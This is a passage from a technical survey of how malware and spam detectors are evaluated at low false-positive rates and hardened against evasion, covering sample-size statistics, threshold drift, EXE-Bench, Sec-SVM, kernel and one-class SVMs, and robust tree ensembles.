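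Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on the share of malware in the test set. A detector with 99% detection and a 1% FPR has an F1 of 0.99 if half the files are malicious. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the same detector at the same threshold has an F1 of about 0.02.

### How many benign files a test needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n benign files. If its true FPR is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest FPR that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

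p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that an FPR is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 benign files with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 files, and two raise it to about 63,000. A detector that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance. If its true FPR is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 30,000 files.

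Many published tests are much smaller. For example, a study of neural networks that detect malicious PDF files reports an FPR of 0.07%, based on two false alarms in 2,698 benign files. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.009% to 0.27%, so the detector might raise anywhere from about 90 to 2,700 false alarms on a million benign files.

Measuring an FPR takes more benign samples than showing that it lies below a limit. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses the normal approximation to estimate that a tester needs about 4/(r²p) benign samples to measure an FPR of p to within a fraction r of its value.

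| FPR | Samples for ±50% | Samples for ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |

The same arithmetic applies to the data used to set the threshold. With 50,000 benign samples and a target of 0.1%, only about 50 samples lie above the threshold, and Berlin estimates the resulting uncertainty at about ±28%.

In the Android competition, DeepTrust raised 49 false alarms on 5,000 apps. The confidence interval for its false-positive rate is roughly 0.7% to 1.3%, so the test can't show that the true rate is below the 1% cap.

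Small tests also tend to underestimate a detector's FPR, even though their estimates are correct on average. If the true FPR is 0.01%, a test on 5,000 benign files gives no false alarms 61% of the time and an estimate of at least 0.02% otherwise. Berlin and Saxe (2016) describe this effect in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*. They conclude that testers need about a million benign files to measure FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, but only about 10,000 malware samples to measure typical detection rates.

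All these formulas assume that the benign files are drawn independently from the files the operator will see. But programs from one vendor or one set of build tools resemble each other, and a detector that misjudges one may misjudge them all, as MalConv did. Ten thousand files from a few Windows installations may therefore carry much less information than the formulas imply. Berlin and Saxe propose measuring error rates separately for categories such as business software and files from download sites, then weighting those rates to match the mix of files on a particular network.

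### How thresholds drift

A threshold that meets a target FPR today can miss it next month, because benign software changes as well as malware. Canale trained boosted trees on three months of Windows files from the BODMAS dataset, set the threshold for a 0.1% FPR, and tested each later month separately. The actual FPR was 0.05% in November 2019, 0.35% in January 2020 and 0.62% in February, and it was back at 0.05% in May. At a million benign files a day, February's rate would produce 6,200 false alarms daily instead of the planned 1,000. The area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986, so monitoring it alone would have missed the problem. Retraining every month cut February's FPR to 0.03%, but January's was still 0.34%.

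A sudden change in the software can shift the false-positive rate more. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of benign programs built with familiar tools and 29.9% of those built with unfamiliar ones. Canale recommends monitoring how often the classifier raises an alert at the chosen threshold. Operators can do this without labels, and because nearly all inputs are benign, a sudden rise usually indicates false alarms.

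Drift can look like an improvement if a test reports only the detection rate. *CITADEL* (2025) examines an earlier Android detector that learns from newly labelled apps. On data from after 2017, the detector missed almost no malware because it was classifying more and more benign apps as malicious.

Operators can reset the threshold with recent benign data alone. Berlin converts each new model's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% FPR and 0.7 to 0.01%. On held-out credit card transactions, the actual FPR was within 2.3% of its target, in relative terms, for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. These transactions came from the same dataset as the calibration data, so the experiment did not test how long a calibration lasts. If benign scores have risen, the operator has to raise the threshold to keep the same FPR, and a detection rate under attack measured at the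 old threshold no longer applies.

### EXE-Bench

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compare 30 Windows malware detectors under common conditions. They trained every detector on the same part of a set of 749,986 files from 2017 or earlier, holding out 10% of the set for validation and 10% for testing. One detector, EMBER GBDT, uses boosted trees with expert-designed features. Five are neural networks that read raw bytes or treat the file as an image. The other 24 are certified versions of four of those networks, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a file. Each certified version classifies many randomly altered copies of the file, or many separate chunks of it, and takes a majority vote.

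The benchmark sets thresholds at a 1% FPR, except for the certified models. Ponte and colleagues left these at a plain majority vote because recalibrating them might interfere with the guarantee, though whether it would is open to question. As a result, only six of the 30 models run at a common FPR. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the certified models a slight advantage, and they rely on F1 to account for those models' false alarms.

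Each model receives four scores between 0 and 1, and its overall score is their average:

- Performance is F1 on the test set.
- The temporal score is the average F1 over ten periods from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of files in each, at the original threshold.
- Robustness is the area under the curve of detection against the number of bytes changed, divided by the largest possible area.
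- The inference score is e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file on an ordinary processor.

| Model | Overall | Performance | Temporal | Robustness | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDnn, certified, fixed-size chunks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
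| NGramConv | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| ResNet18 (image-based) | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| BBDnn, certified, random deletion | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| AvastConv | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The boosted trees ranked first overall and on every measure except speed. They were the only model with almost perfect detection at a 0.1% FPR. MalConv nearly matched them on the ordinary test but did far worse under attack and on newer files.

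To compute the robustness score, Ponte and colleagues started from 5,000 programs and used three kinds of attack. These overwrite part of the file header, insert content after the headers, or add material from benign programs. An attacker could query the detector up to 500 times per file. Apart from the trees, only the network BBDnn and its certified versions scored above 0.2, and ResNet18 failed against even the weakest attacks. BBDnn reads only about the first 100 KB of a file, so much of the inserted material may have been outside the part it reads. That would help against these attacks but not necessarily against others.

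Certification lowered BBDnn's robustness from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62. The guarantees cover small changes, but some of these attacks insert megabytes of benign material, which can turn many of the chunks' votes benign. The certified models also had an easier test, using only files optimised against other models, because attacking the certified models directly would have taken too much computing power.

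On newer files, F1 fell for every model except the one in last place. For the leading models, it fluctuated from period to period instead of declining steadily. The dates are uncertain because they come from timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can forge. The last period also accounts for 43% of the weight. F1 doesn't distinguish between missing more malware and flagging more benign files, and an operator would respond differently to each.

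The overall ranking depends heavily on the equal weighting. Without the inference score, the random-deletion version of BBDnn rises from 22nd place to fourth. The benchmark also leaves out adversarial training, in which a model trains on malware altered to evade it. The fastest published method took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, about half as many as EXE-Bench used for training.

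## Support vector machines with evenly spread weights

Many linear detectors use yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. Such a detector adds up the weights of the features that are present, so switching one feature on or off changes the score by that feature's weight. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, an attacker who changes only those features can remove most of the malicious score. Spreading the weight over many features forces the attacker to change more of them.

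### From good words to gradients

Research on this weakness began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker already knew everything about the classifier. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they tested attacks that add words typical of legitimate email.

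According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words to spam did not get it past a naive Bayes filter, a linear detector with one weight per word. Many such words are as common in spam as in legitimate email, so their weights are close to zero. The attacker needs to add words with large negative weights.

In a kernel SVM or a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so there is no fixed list of good words. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) instead used the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature at the current point. Their simulated attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while staying within the attack budget. They tested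 this on detectors of malicious PDF files and found the detectors easy to evade.

The attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below the threshold, because an operator could lower the threshold slightly and catch inputs that barely pass.

### How Sec-SVM limits each weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, developed Sec-SVM to strengthen Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin examines an app's code and its manifest, a file that lists the app's components and permissions, without running the app. A linear SVM then computes the score

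f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

where each xₖ is 1 if feature k is present and 0 otherwise. Let y be +1 for a malicious training example and −1 for a benign one. An ordinary SVM chooses the weights and b to minimise

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × (sum of max(0, 1 − y f(x)) over the training examples)

The first part penalises large weights. The second part, the hinge loss, is zero if an example's score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. Otherwise, the loss grows with the shortfall. C sets the balance between the two parts.

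Sec-SVM minimises the same expression but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. After each training step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its bounds to the nearer bound.

Dividing every weight by ten would not help, because the malicious scores would shrink just as much. The hinge loss discourages this by penalising malicious scores below 1. With small weights, the detector can reach a score of 1 only by using many features.

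The benefit follows from a short calculation. Changing K features lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, ignoring their signs. Therefore

drop in score ≤ K × largest weight

Capping the largest weight is thus a suitable defense against attackers who change a few features completely. A different penalty may be better against an attacker who changes all the features slightly. Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), shows that if the attacker's budget limits the straight-line distance in feature space, the largest possible drop depends on the sum of the squared weights, which an ordinary SVM already keeps small.

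Russu tested both cases on images of handwritten digits, treating 9s as malicious and 8s as benign. An infinity-norm SVM, which penalises its largest weight, was much more robust than an ordinary SVM when the attacker changed a few pixels a lot, but less robust when the attacker changed many pixels a little. On spam, where attackers change whole words, the infinity-norm SVM was again more robust.

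### The cap and the threshold

Suppose a malicious app scores 3.0 above the threshold and no weight is larger than 0.5. Each change lowers the score by at most 0.5, so the attacker needs at least six changes to bring it down to the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold by 1.0 to cut false alarms, the app is only 2.0 above it, and four changes may be enough, a third fewer than before, even though the cap on the weights is the same.

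Demontis and colleagues found that the largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. It was about 1 in an older defence that averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random part of the data and half of the features. Averaging spreads the weights because an SVM that lacks a strong feature has to rely on other features. The table applies these three figures to the example.

| Detector | Largest weight | Fewest changes, 3.0 above threshold | Fewest changes, 2.0 above threshold |
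|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Averaged SVMs | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

Real apps will not score equally far above the threshold under all three detectors, so the rows show only the effect of the cap. The counts are also minimums. An attacker may need more changes because some of the largest weights belong to features the attacker can't alter.

Adding a feature lowers the score only if the feature's weight is negative, so the lower bound on weights limits an attacker who can only add features. If that bound were −0.1, one of the values Demontis and colleagues tried, the attacker in the example would need at least 30 additions, or 20 after the operator raised the threshold.

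Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds that maximised detection at a 1% FPR without an attack, plus one hundredth of the average detection under attack. They used this small factor for robustness to avoid losing too much detection when there was no attack. The resulting detectors had larger positive weights than negative ones, so attacks on Sec-SVM mostly removed features typical of malware, whereas attacks on the ordinary SVM mostly added features. Removing features from a working app is harder because a single mistake can stop it from running.

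### Results for Sec-SVM

The Drebin dataset contains 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, gave the simulated attacker another 30,000 to learn from, and used the remaining 67,000 or so for testing. They kept the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million.

Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected more than 96% of the malware at a 1% FPR, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. An attacker who knew the detector completely could lower the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change fifteen to lower Sec-SVM's rate to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, though the ratio is 7.5.

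Sec-SVM's performance also declined more slowly against an attacker who trained a substitute detector on separate data. Attackers who imitated the features of benign apps needed more changes, but enough changes made the feature lists of malicious and benign apps nearly identical, and then no choice of weights can separate the two classes.

Another version of Sec-SVM used only manifest features, which the simulated attacker could add but not remove. Even without an attack, it detected significantly less malware than the others.

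Sec-SVM did worse in later tests. In the 2025 Android competition, it lost most of its detections when attackers changed 25 features. In the 2026 MalSets benchmark, an attacker with full knowledge of Sec-SVM evaded it completely.

Spreading the weights also makes a detector larger, which can be a problem on phones. Russu's compromise, the octagonal SVM, penalises both the largest absolute weight and the sum of the absolute weights. On PDF malware described by 100 features, it set 69% of the weights to zero, while the infinity-norm SVM set none. The infinity-norm SVM was the most robust. The octagonal SVM's weights were less evenly spread than the ordinary SVM's, but it still did better under attack. According to Russu, this is because the attacker could only add features, while the measure of evenness covered all the weights.

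### Enclosing the benign class

A kernel SVM compares each input with the training examples:

g(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ) + b

Here k measures similarity, and α is positive for malicious examples and negative for benign ones. The Laplacian kernel is k(x, xᵢ) = e^(−γD), where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the features of x and xᵢ. The parameter γ sets how quickly similarity falls as D grows.

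Far from all the training examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the score is close to b. If b is below the threshold, the detector classifies every file there as benign, even though no benign training example is nearby. Training does little to prevent this because it penalizes errors only on the training examples. An attacker can then evade detection by making a file unlike known malware, without making it resemble anything benign.

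If b is above the threshold, the detector flags inputs in the empty regions and passes only those close enough to known benign inputs. The attacker then has to imitate benign inputs, which is usually harder.

The drawback is false alarms on unusual benign inputs, such as a program built with rare tools. If 0.5% of benign inputs lie outside the enclosed area, the FPR is at least 0.5%. An operator with a limit of 0.1% then has to loosen the boundary until at least four fifths of those inputs pass, which also lets through malicious inputs in the same places.

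Raising the threshold can undo the defence entirely. If b is 0.2, the detector flags the empty regions at a threshold of 0 but passes all of them at 0.3.

*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) adjusts the kernel and the penalties for training errors to enclose benign data more tightly. Russu's thesis recommends the Laplacian kernel against attackers who change few features. If an attacker's changes add up to K, the similarity to any malicious training example falls by at most a fraction 1 − e^(−γK), which is about 10% when γ = 0.01 and K = 10. A smaller γ makes the score less sensitive to each change.

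Russu applies this limit to the whole score, but it holds only for the malicious examples. The attacker can also lower the score by moving closer to benign examples, whose similarity can grow by a factor of up to e^(γK).

The other adjustments are to penalise training errors on the two classes differently, or to give each class its own γ. Russu tested both on PDF files containing JavaScript, with 5,000 files for training and 5,000 for testing. The simulated attacker could add function calls but not remove them. At a 1% FPR, both adjusted versions detected more malware under attack than the standard Laplacian SVM, and unequal penalties worked better than unequal γ values. For linear SVMs, unequal penalties had helped only slightly, because it was hard to gain robustness while keeping the FPR at 1%. Russu warns that the best penalties may change if the operator later adjusts b to meet an FPR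 limit.

### One-and-a-half-class detectors

A one-class detector learns a single class and treats everything else as an anomaly. When it is trained on benign inputs, its decision boundary encloses them by design, but it uses no information about malware and tends to perform poorly at low FPRs. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) combines a one-class detector with an ordinary two-class detector.

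Their system scores each input with three SVMs: a two-class SVM, a one-class SVM trained on benign inputs, and a one-class SVM trained on malicious inputs. A final one-class SVM learns which combinations of scores are normal for benign inputs and flags the rest. The system can therefore flag a malicious file that the two-class SVM scores as benign if its other scores are unusual.

They tested the system on 5,000 emails and 2,000 PDF files, using half of each set for training, and averaged the detection rate over all FPRs up to 1%. Without an attack, the combined system matched the two-class SVM on spam and did slightly worse on PDF files. The combined system's detection rate fell more slowly than the two-class SVM's as the attacker changed more words or added more PDF keywords. The attacker knew the whole system and followed its gradient, but the final SVM's score is almost flat far from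 benign inputs. The gradient therefore gives little guidance there, and a different search might have found more evasions.

Russu built a similar system from a random forest, a one-class SVM and a one-class combiner. The simulated attacker added features from more and more benign files to each malicious one. The forest's detection rate fell sharply, especially on Flash files, while the combined system still detected most of the altered malware. But the attacker did not tailor the additions to the one-class parts, so this was an easier test than the gradient attack.

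The table compares the main experiments that fixed a single FPR. The numbers of benign test inputs and false alarms are estimates based on the size of each dataset and the share used for testing.

| Defence | Test data | Benign test inputs | False alarms allowed | Largest budget or main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | Android apps | 64,000 | 640 (1% FPR) | 60% detection after 15 changes, against 2 for the ordinary SVM |
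| Infinity-norm SVM | Emails | 1,250 | 12 (1% FPR) | Up to 15 words; more robust than the ordinary SVM |
| Adjusted Laplacian SVMs | PDF files with JavaScript | 1,470 | 15 (1% FPR) | Up to 100 additions; more robust than the standard version |
| Forest with one-class SVMs | PDF files with JavaScript | 1,570 | 3 (0.2% FPR) | Features from up to 50 benign files; more robust than the forest alone |
| Forest with one-class SVMs | Flash files | 1,330 | 13 (1% FPR) | Features from up to 6 benign files; more robust than the forest alone |

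Only the Android test had enough benign inputs to measure a 1% FPR precisely. At 0.1%, the four smaller tests would allow only one or two false alarms each, so a single unusual benign file could noticeably change the threshold and the measured robustness.

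## Robust decision trees and tree ensembles

Unlike a linear detector, a decision tree has no weights to limit. Its score stays constant while an input remains in the same leaf and jumps when a feature crosses a split. If a tree tests whether a file is larger than 500 KB, two almost identical files of 499 KB and 501 KB can reach leaves with opposite verdicts.

Ordinary training does not guard against this because it ignores how close the training examples lie to a split. At each node, it tries many features and thresholds and keeps the split that best separates malicious examples from benign ones. Combining many trees smooths out some of the jumps. But the trees tend to split on the same informative features at similar values, so one small change can send an input to a different leaf in several trees.

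### Computing the smallest evading change

An attacker can't follow the gradient of a tree ensemble, because the score is flat almost everywhere. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, instead wrote evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only the answers to the trees' tests affect the score, so the program does not have to consider every possible feature value. It has four parts:

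- A variable for each test is 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Tests on the same feature have to agree, since a value below 6.5 is also below 7.
- A variable for each leaf is 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. Each tree has exactly one such leaf, and it must match the answers to the tests above it.
- The scores of these leaves must add up to a total on the other side of the threshold.
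- The solver minimises the size of the change. The cheapest way to move a feature into a given range is to stop at the nearest edge.

For example, a detector might add the scores of two trees that use features A and B. The first tree gives +2 if A is at least 7 and −1 otherwise. The second gives −1 if A is below 6.5. If A is 6.5 or more, it gives +1 if B is below 10 and −2 otherwise. The detector flags any input with a total of 0 or more. A malicious file with A = 7.1 and B = 8 has a total of 3.

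| Region | Total score | Smallest change that gets there |
|---|---|---|
| A ≥ 7, B < 10 | 3 | none |
| A ≥ 7, B ≥ 10 | 0 | B up by 2 |
| 6.5 ≤ A < 7, B < 10 | 0 | A down by just over 0.1 |
| 6.5 ≤ A < 7, B ≥ 10 | −3 | A down by just over 0.1 and B up by 2 |
| A < 6.5, any B | −2 | A down by just over 0.6 |

An attacker who wants to change only one feature has to lower A by just over 0.6. If the operator raises the threshold to 1 to reduce false alarms, lowering A by just over 0.1 is enough.

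The smallest evasion also depends on how size is measured. Changing both features makes two changes instead of one, but A then moves only a sixth as far. Kantchelian and colleagues used four measures: the number of features changed, the sum of the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change in any one feature.

"Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers" proves that even deciding whether an ensemble has any input with a score above zero is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. The paper's solver still handled a model with 1,000 boosted trees. The researchers tested seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that every model classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest each made only four or five mistakes on 1,990 test images, yet they were the easiest models to evade by all four measures of how much an image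 had to change. The comparison somewhat favours the neural network and the kernel SVM, because the researchers could attack these only with approximate methods, which may miss smaller changes.

The digit-test result seems to conflict with EXE-Bench, where boosted trees were the most robust of 30 malware detectors, but the attacker in EXE-Bench was much more limited. That attacker had to edit working programs and had at most 500 queries, and the trees used expert-designed features that are hard to adjust one at a time. The attacker in the digit test knew the whole model and could set each pixel independently.

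### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, using a fast approximate search for the changes that would most increase the current model's error. They trained the next tree on both the original and altered images, all correctly labeled. Across 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images.

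The hardened model made four mistakes on the test images instead of five, and it resisted changes to a few pixels better than any other model. By the other three measures, it was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees. Its advantage against few-pixel changes is somewhat uncertain because the solver had not finished after a day on this model. The researchers instead reported the smallest evasion it found in an hour, and smaller ones may exist.

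Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that adversarial training works less well for boosted trees than for neural networks because boosting never revises a tree once it is in the ensemble. Altered images from late rounds therefore influence only the late trees, and the fragile early trees remain. In a neural network, adversarial training keeps adjusting all the weights.

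The weakness may matter less for detectors with yes-or-no features. Switching such a feature always changes it by 1, so an attack that changes the fewest features also has the smallest total change and the shortest straight-line distance. However, Kantchelian and colleagues did not test on security data.

### Choosing splits for the worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues build robustness into every split, from the first tree onwards. They assume that an attacker can move each feature up or down by a fixed amount, here called the reach. Training then proceeds as follows at each node:

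1. Pick a feature and a candidate threshold.
2. Find the training points that lie within reach of the threshold. Each of these may fall on either side, while the others cannot cross.
3. Find the assignment of these points that makes the split separate the classes worst.
4. Repeat for every feature and threshold, and keep the split with the best worst case.

Suppose eight files reach a node. On some feature, the benign files have values 10, 20, 30 and 47, and the malicious files have values 49, 52, 80 and 90. The reach is 5, and the tree flags files above the split. Real training scores a split by how mixed its two sides are, but counting mistakes is enough to show the method.

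| Split | Mistakes if nothing moves | Points within reach | Mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5 | 1 (flags 47) | none | 1 |
| 48 | 0 | 47, 49, 52 | 3 |
| 50.5 | 1 (misses 49) | 47, 49, 52 | 3 |
| 66 | 2 (misses 49 and 52) | none | 2 |

The other three possible splits make at least three mistakes in the worst case. Ordinary training therefore chooses 48, which makes no mistakes unless someone moves a point, and robust training chooses 38.5. The robust split catches all four malicious files even under attack, but it always flags the benign file at 47, which raises the FPR from zero to 25% in this tiny sample. Robust training doesn't limit false alarms, because it treats them the same as missed attacks.

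If an attacker can move m points across a split, there are 2^m possible assignments, too many to check at every split. For boosted trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues check only four: leave the points where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or move each to the opposite side. With the split at 48, these give 0, 2, 1 and 3 mistakes, so the four include the true worst case. With the split at 50.5, they give at most two mistakes and miss the worst case, which moves 47 and 52 but leaves 49 where it is.

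On 11 datasets, the method increased the average change needed for evasion by a factor of 1.15 to 5.2, measured by the largest change in any feature. On the web spam dataset, the factor was about two, but the error rate also doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the effect on false alarms is unclear.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, improved the search for the worst assignment. Their algorithm takes the points within reach one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. On four datasets, it found a worse assignment than the four-case shortcut did in 88% to almost 100% of the splits it evaluated. Its trees were harder to evade, but sometimes had a much higher FPR. On a dataset of genetic sequences, the FPR was 2.6% for ordinary boosted trees, 4.4% with the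 four-case shortcut and 7.4% with the new algorithm.

A robust forest can also have a misleadingly low FPR. On a dataset in which 90% of examples are negative, fooling a robust random forest took input changes four times as large as fooling an ordinary one, and the robust forest's FPR was only 0.08%. But its FPR was low because it seldom flagged anything, and the area under its ROC curve was just 0.75.

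### Features with different costs

A uniform reach, which lets an attacker change every feature by up to the same amount, describes most attackers poorly. A spammer can register a new domain name more cheaply than rent a new server, and a malware author can add an unused library more easily than remove one that the program needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore give each feature its own reach, with separate values for increases and decreases. The reach can also depend on the class, and can be set to zero for benign points, for example.

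In the eight-file example, suppose that benign files don't move and that the attacker can raise the feature but can't afford to lower it. No file can then cross the split at 48 in a harmful direction, so training can use that split and the false alarm disappears. Fixing the benign files alone would not be enough. If the attacker could still lower the feature by 5, the malicious files at 49 and 52 could both escape, and 38.5 would remain the best split. (Monotone boosted trees go further and never let the score fall when a feature increases.)

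Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the method on tweets containing links, using a test set of 55,732 spam and 71,070 benign tweets. The 25 features included measures of the redirect chain behind a link, the servers hosting the landing page, and the account's activity. The researchers ranked the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. For instance, they ranked the cost of lowering the number of domains per landing-page server as high because the spammer would have to rent more servers from companies that tolerate abuse.

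They then used the integer program to find the lowest-cost evasion, weighting changes to higher-cost features more heavily. The table gives the average evasion cost relative to that for ordinary boosted trees. For the cost-aware models, the four percentages show how far a feature can move, as a share of its range, when changing it has negligible, low, medium or high cost.

| Training | Attacker's cost | FPR at default threshold | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR |
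|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.89% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| Uniform reach of 3%, four-case shortcut | 8.0 | 5.49% | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Cost-aware: 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 9.9 | 2.05% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Cost-aware: 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 10.6 | 4.09% | 79.5% | 98.9% |

The paper highlights the 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, but the model that achieved it would be a bad choice for most operators. At a 1% FPR, it misses about 11,400 of the unaltered spam tweets, while an ordinarily trained model misses about 145. The model with smaller reaches misses about 2,200 and raises the cost of evasion almost as much. At a 5% FPR, the two cost-aware models are much more alike, so a test at that setting would not have shown most of the difference.

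Larger reaches did not always raise the attacker's cost further. With reaches of 32%, 16%, 8% and 0%, the attacker's cost was only 3.4 times what it was against an ordinarily trained model, and the FPR rose to 9.6%. Training apparently failed to find useful splits when so many points could cross them.

The gain is hard to translate into practice for two reasons. The researchers measured it at the default thresholds, where the robust models have higher FPRs than the ordinary one. Raising their thresholds to reach a 1% FPR would make evasion easier, but the researchers did not measure by how much. The robust ensembles were also much larger, with 150 trees up to 24 levels deep, compared with 30 trees up to eight levels deep for the ordinary model, so some of the gain may come from size.

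The feature changes allowed during training in this experiment applied to both classes, so the model was also trained to resist changes to benign tweets that nobody has a reason to make. Leaving the benign tweets unchanged during training might have reduced false positives.

### Better trees and the cost of checking them

All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at one node and then move on to the next. This can fail badly if the class depends on two features jointly, because neither feature looks useful alone. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead optimise all the splits of a tree together. They count a training example as a mistake if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label. The constraints include the attack, and a single minimisation finds the best tree of a given depth.

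Across eight datasets, the best version of this method correctly classified an average of 73.5% of test examples under attack after 30 minutes of training. This version started from a tree built by GROOT, an earlier greedy method by the same researchers that quickly computes the exact worst case for each split. When Vos and Verwer could prove which tree was optimal for the training data, GROOT's accuracy under attack was usually within 5% of that tree's. Better optimisation can therefore improve small trees only slightly. For most datasets, they could prove optimality only up to a depth of two, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles as large as those in the spam experiment.

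Vos and Verwer also calculate the highest accuracy any model could reach under attack by pairing examples from opposite classes, as Bhagoji and colleagues did. They recommend doing this before choosing an attack budget. If the budget is too large, the best classifier always predicts the more common class, which for most security detectors means never raising an alarm.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compares eight training methods, including GROOT and a random forest built with the robust splits of Chen, Zhang and colleagues. On a fraud dataset, an ordinary random forest classified 77% of cases correctly without an attack and 10% under attack. GROOT classified 76% correctly under attack after 2.5 seconds of training. A robust boosting method reached 78% but took 47 minutes to train.

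The ordinary forest's collapse is surprisingly large, since the researchers chose an attack budget that would overturn only about a tenth of a similar forest's correct decisions. The robustness of ordinary forests may therefore vary a lot with their settings. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can score well under attack by mostly predicting the larger class. They report no FPRs, so the fraud result does not show how many honest customers GROOT would flag.

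For the forests built with fast robust training, checking robustness with the integer program took 10 to 100 times as long as training. The checking time grew steeply with the number and depth of the trees. An operator who changes the threshold has to repeat the check, because the smallest change that evades detection depends on the threshold.

### Adversarial training on malicious packages

The attacks in *One Detector Fits All* work in problem space by altering source code, whereas integer programs work in feature space. The study concerns malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Its detector uses XGBoost, a popular system for training boosted trees, with features that count, for example, security-sensitive commands and signs of hidden code.

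The researchers rewrote malicious packages without changing what the packages do, for example by encoding text or renaming functions. A search program chose the rewrites that lowered the detector's score most. The researchers then trained a new detector on the original packages plus a fifth of the altered ones, and ran the search again against the new detector.

| Detector | Detection at 1% FPR, original packages | Detection at 1% FPR, altered packages |
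|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Adversarial training raised detection of altered packages to about 3.6 times its earlier level, with no loss on the originals. The study calls this a 2.5-fold improvement, dividing the increase by the starting value. The new attacks targeted the retrained detector, which makes the result more convincing than a test on old attacks would be. But they used the same kinds of rewriting as the training examples, so an attacker who invented another kind might do better.

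An earlier experiment tested whether hardening helps against unfamiliar threats. Some malware generates thousands of domain names a day and contacts its operators through one of them, so defenders train classifiers to recognise the names. In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) trained a neural network to generate names that a second network could not distinguish from those of popular websites. A random forest with hand-designed features also misclassified many of these names as legitimate. Training the forest on them improved its detection of names from malware families absent from its training data.

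The two experiments measure different benefits. The package detector was tested against an attack it had trained on, and the gain was very large. The domain-name forest was trained on artificial names and tested on names from real malware, which is harder and closer to what a defender needs. Training on artificial names could also lead the forest to flag more genuine websites, because the network generates names that look legitimate and the forest is taught to treat them as malicious.

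### Live results on PyPI

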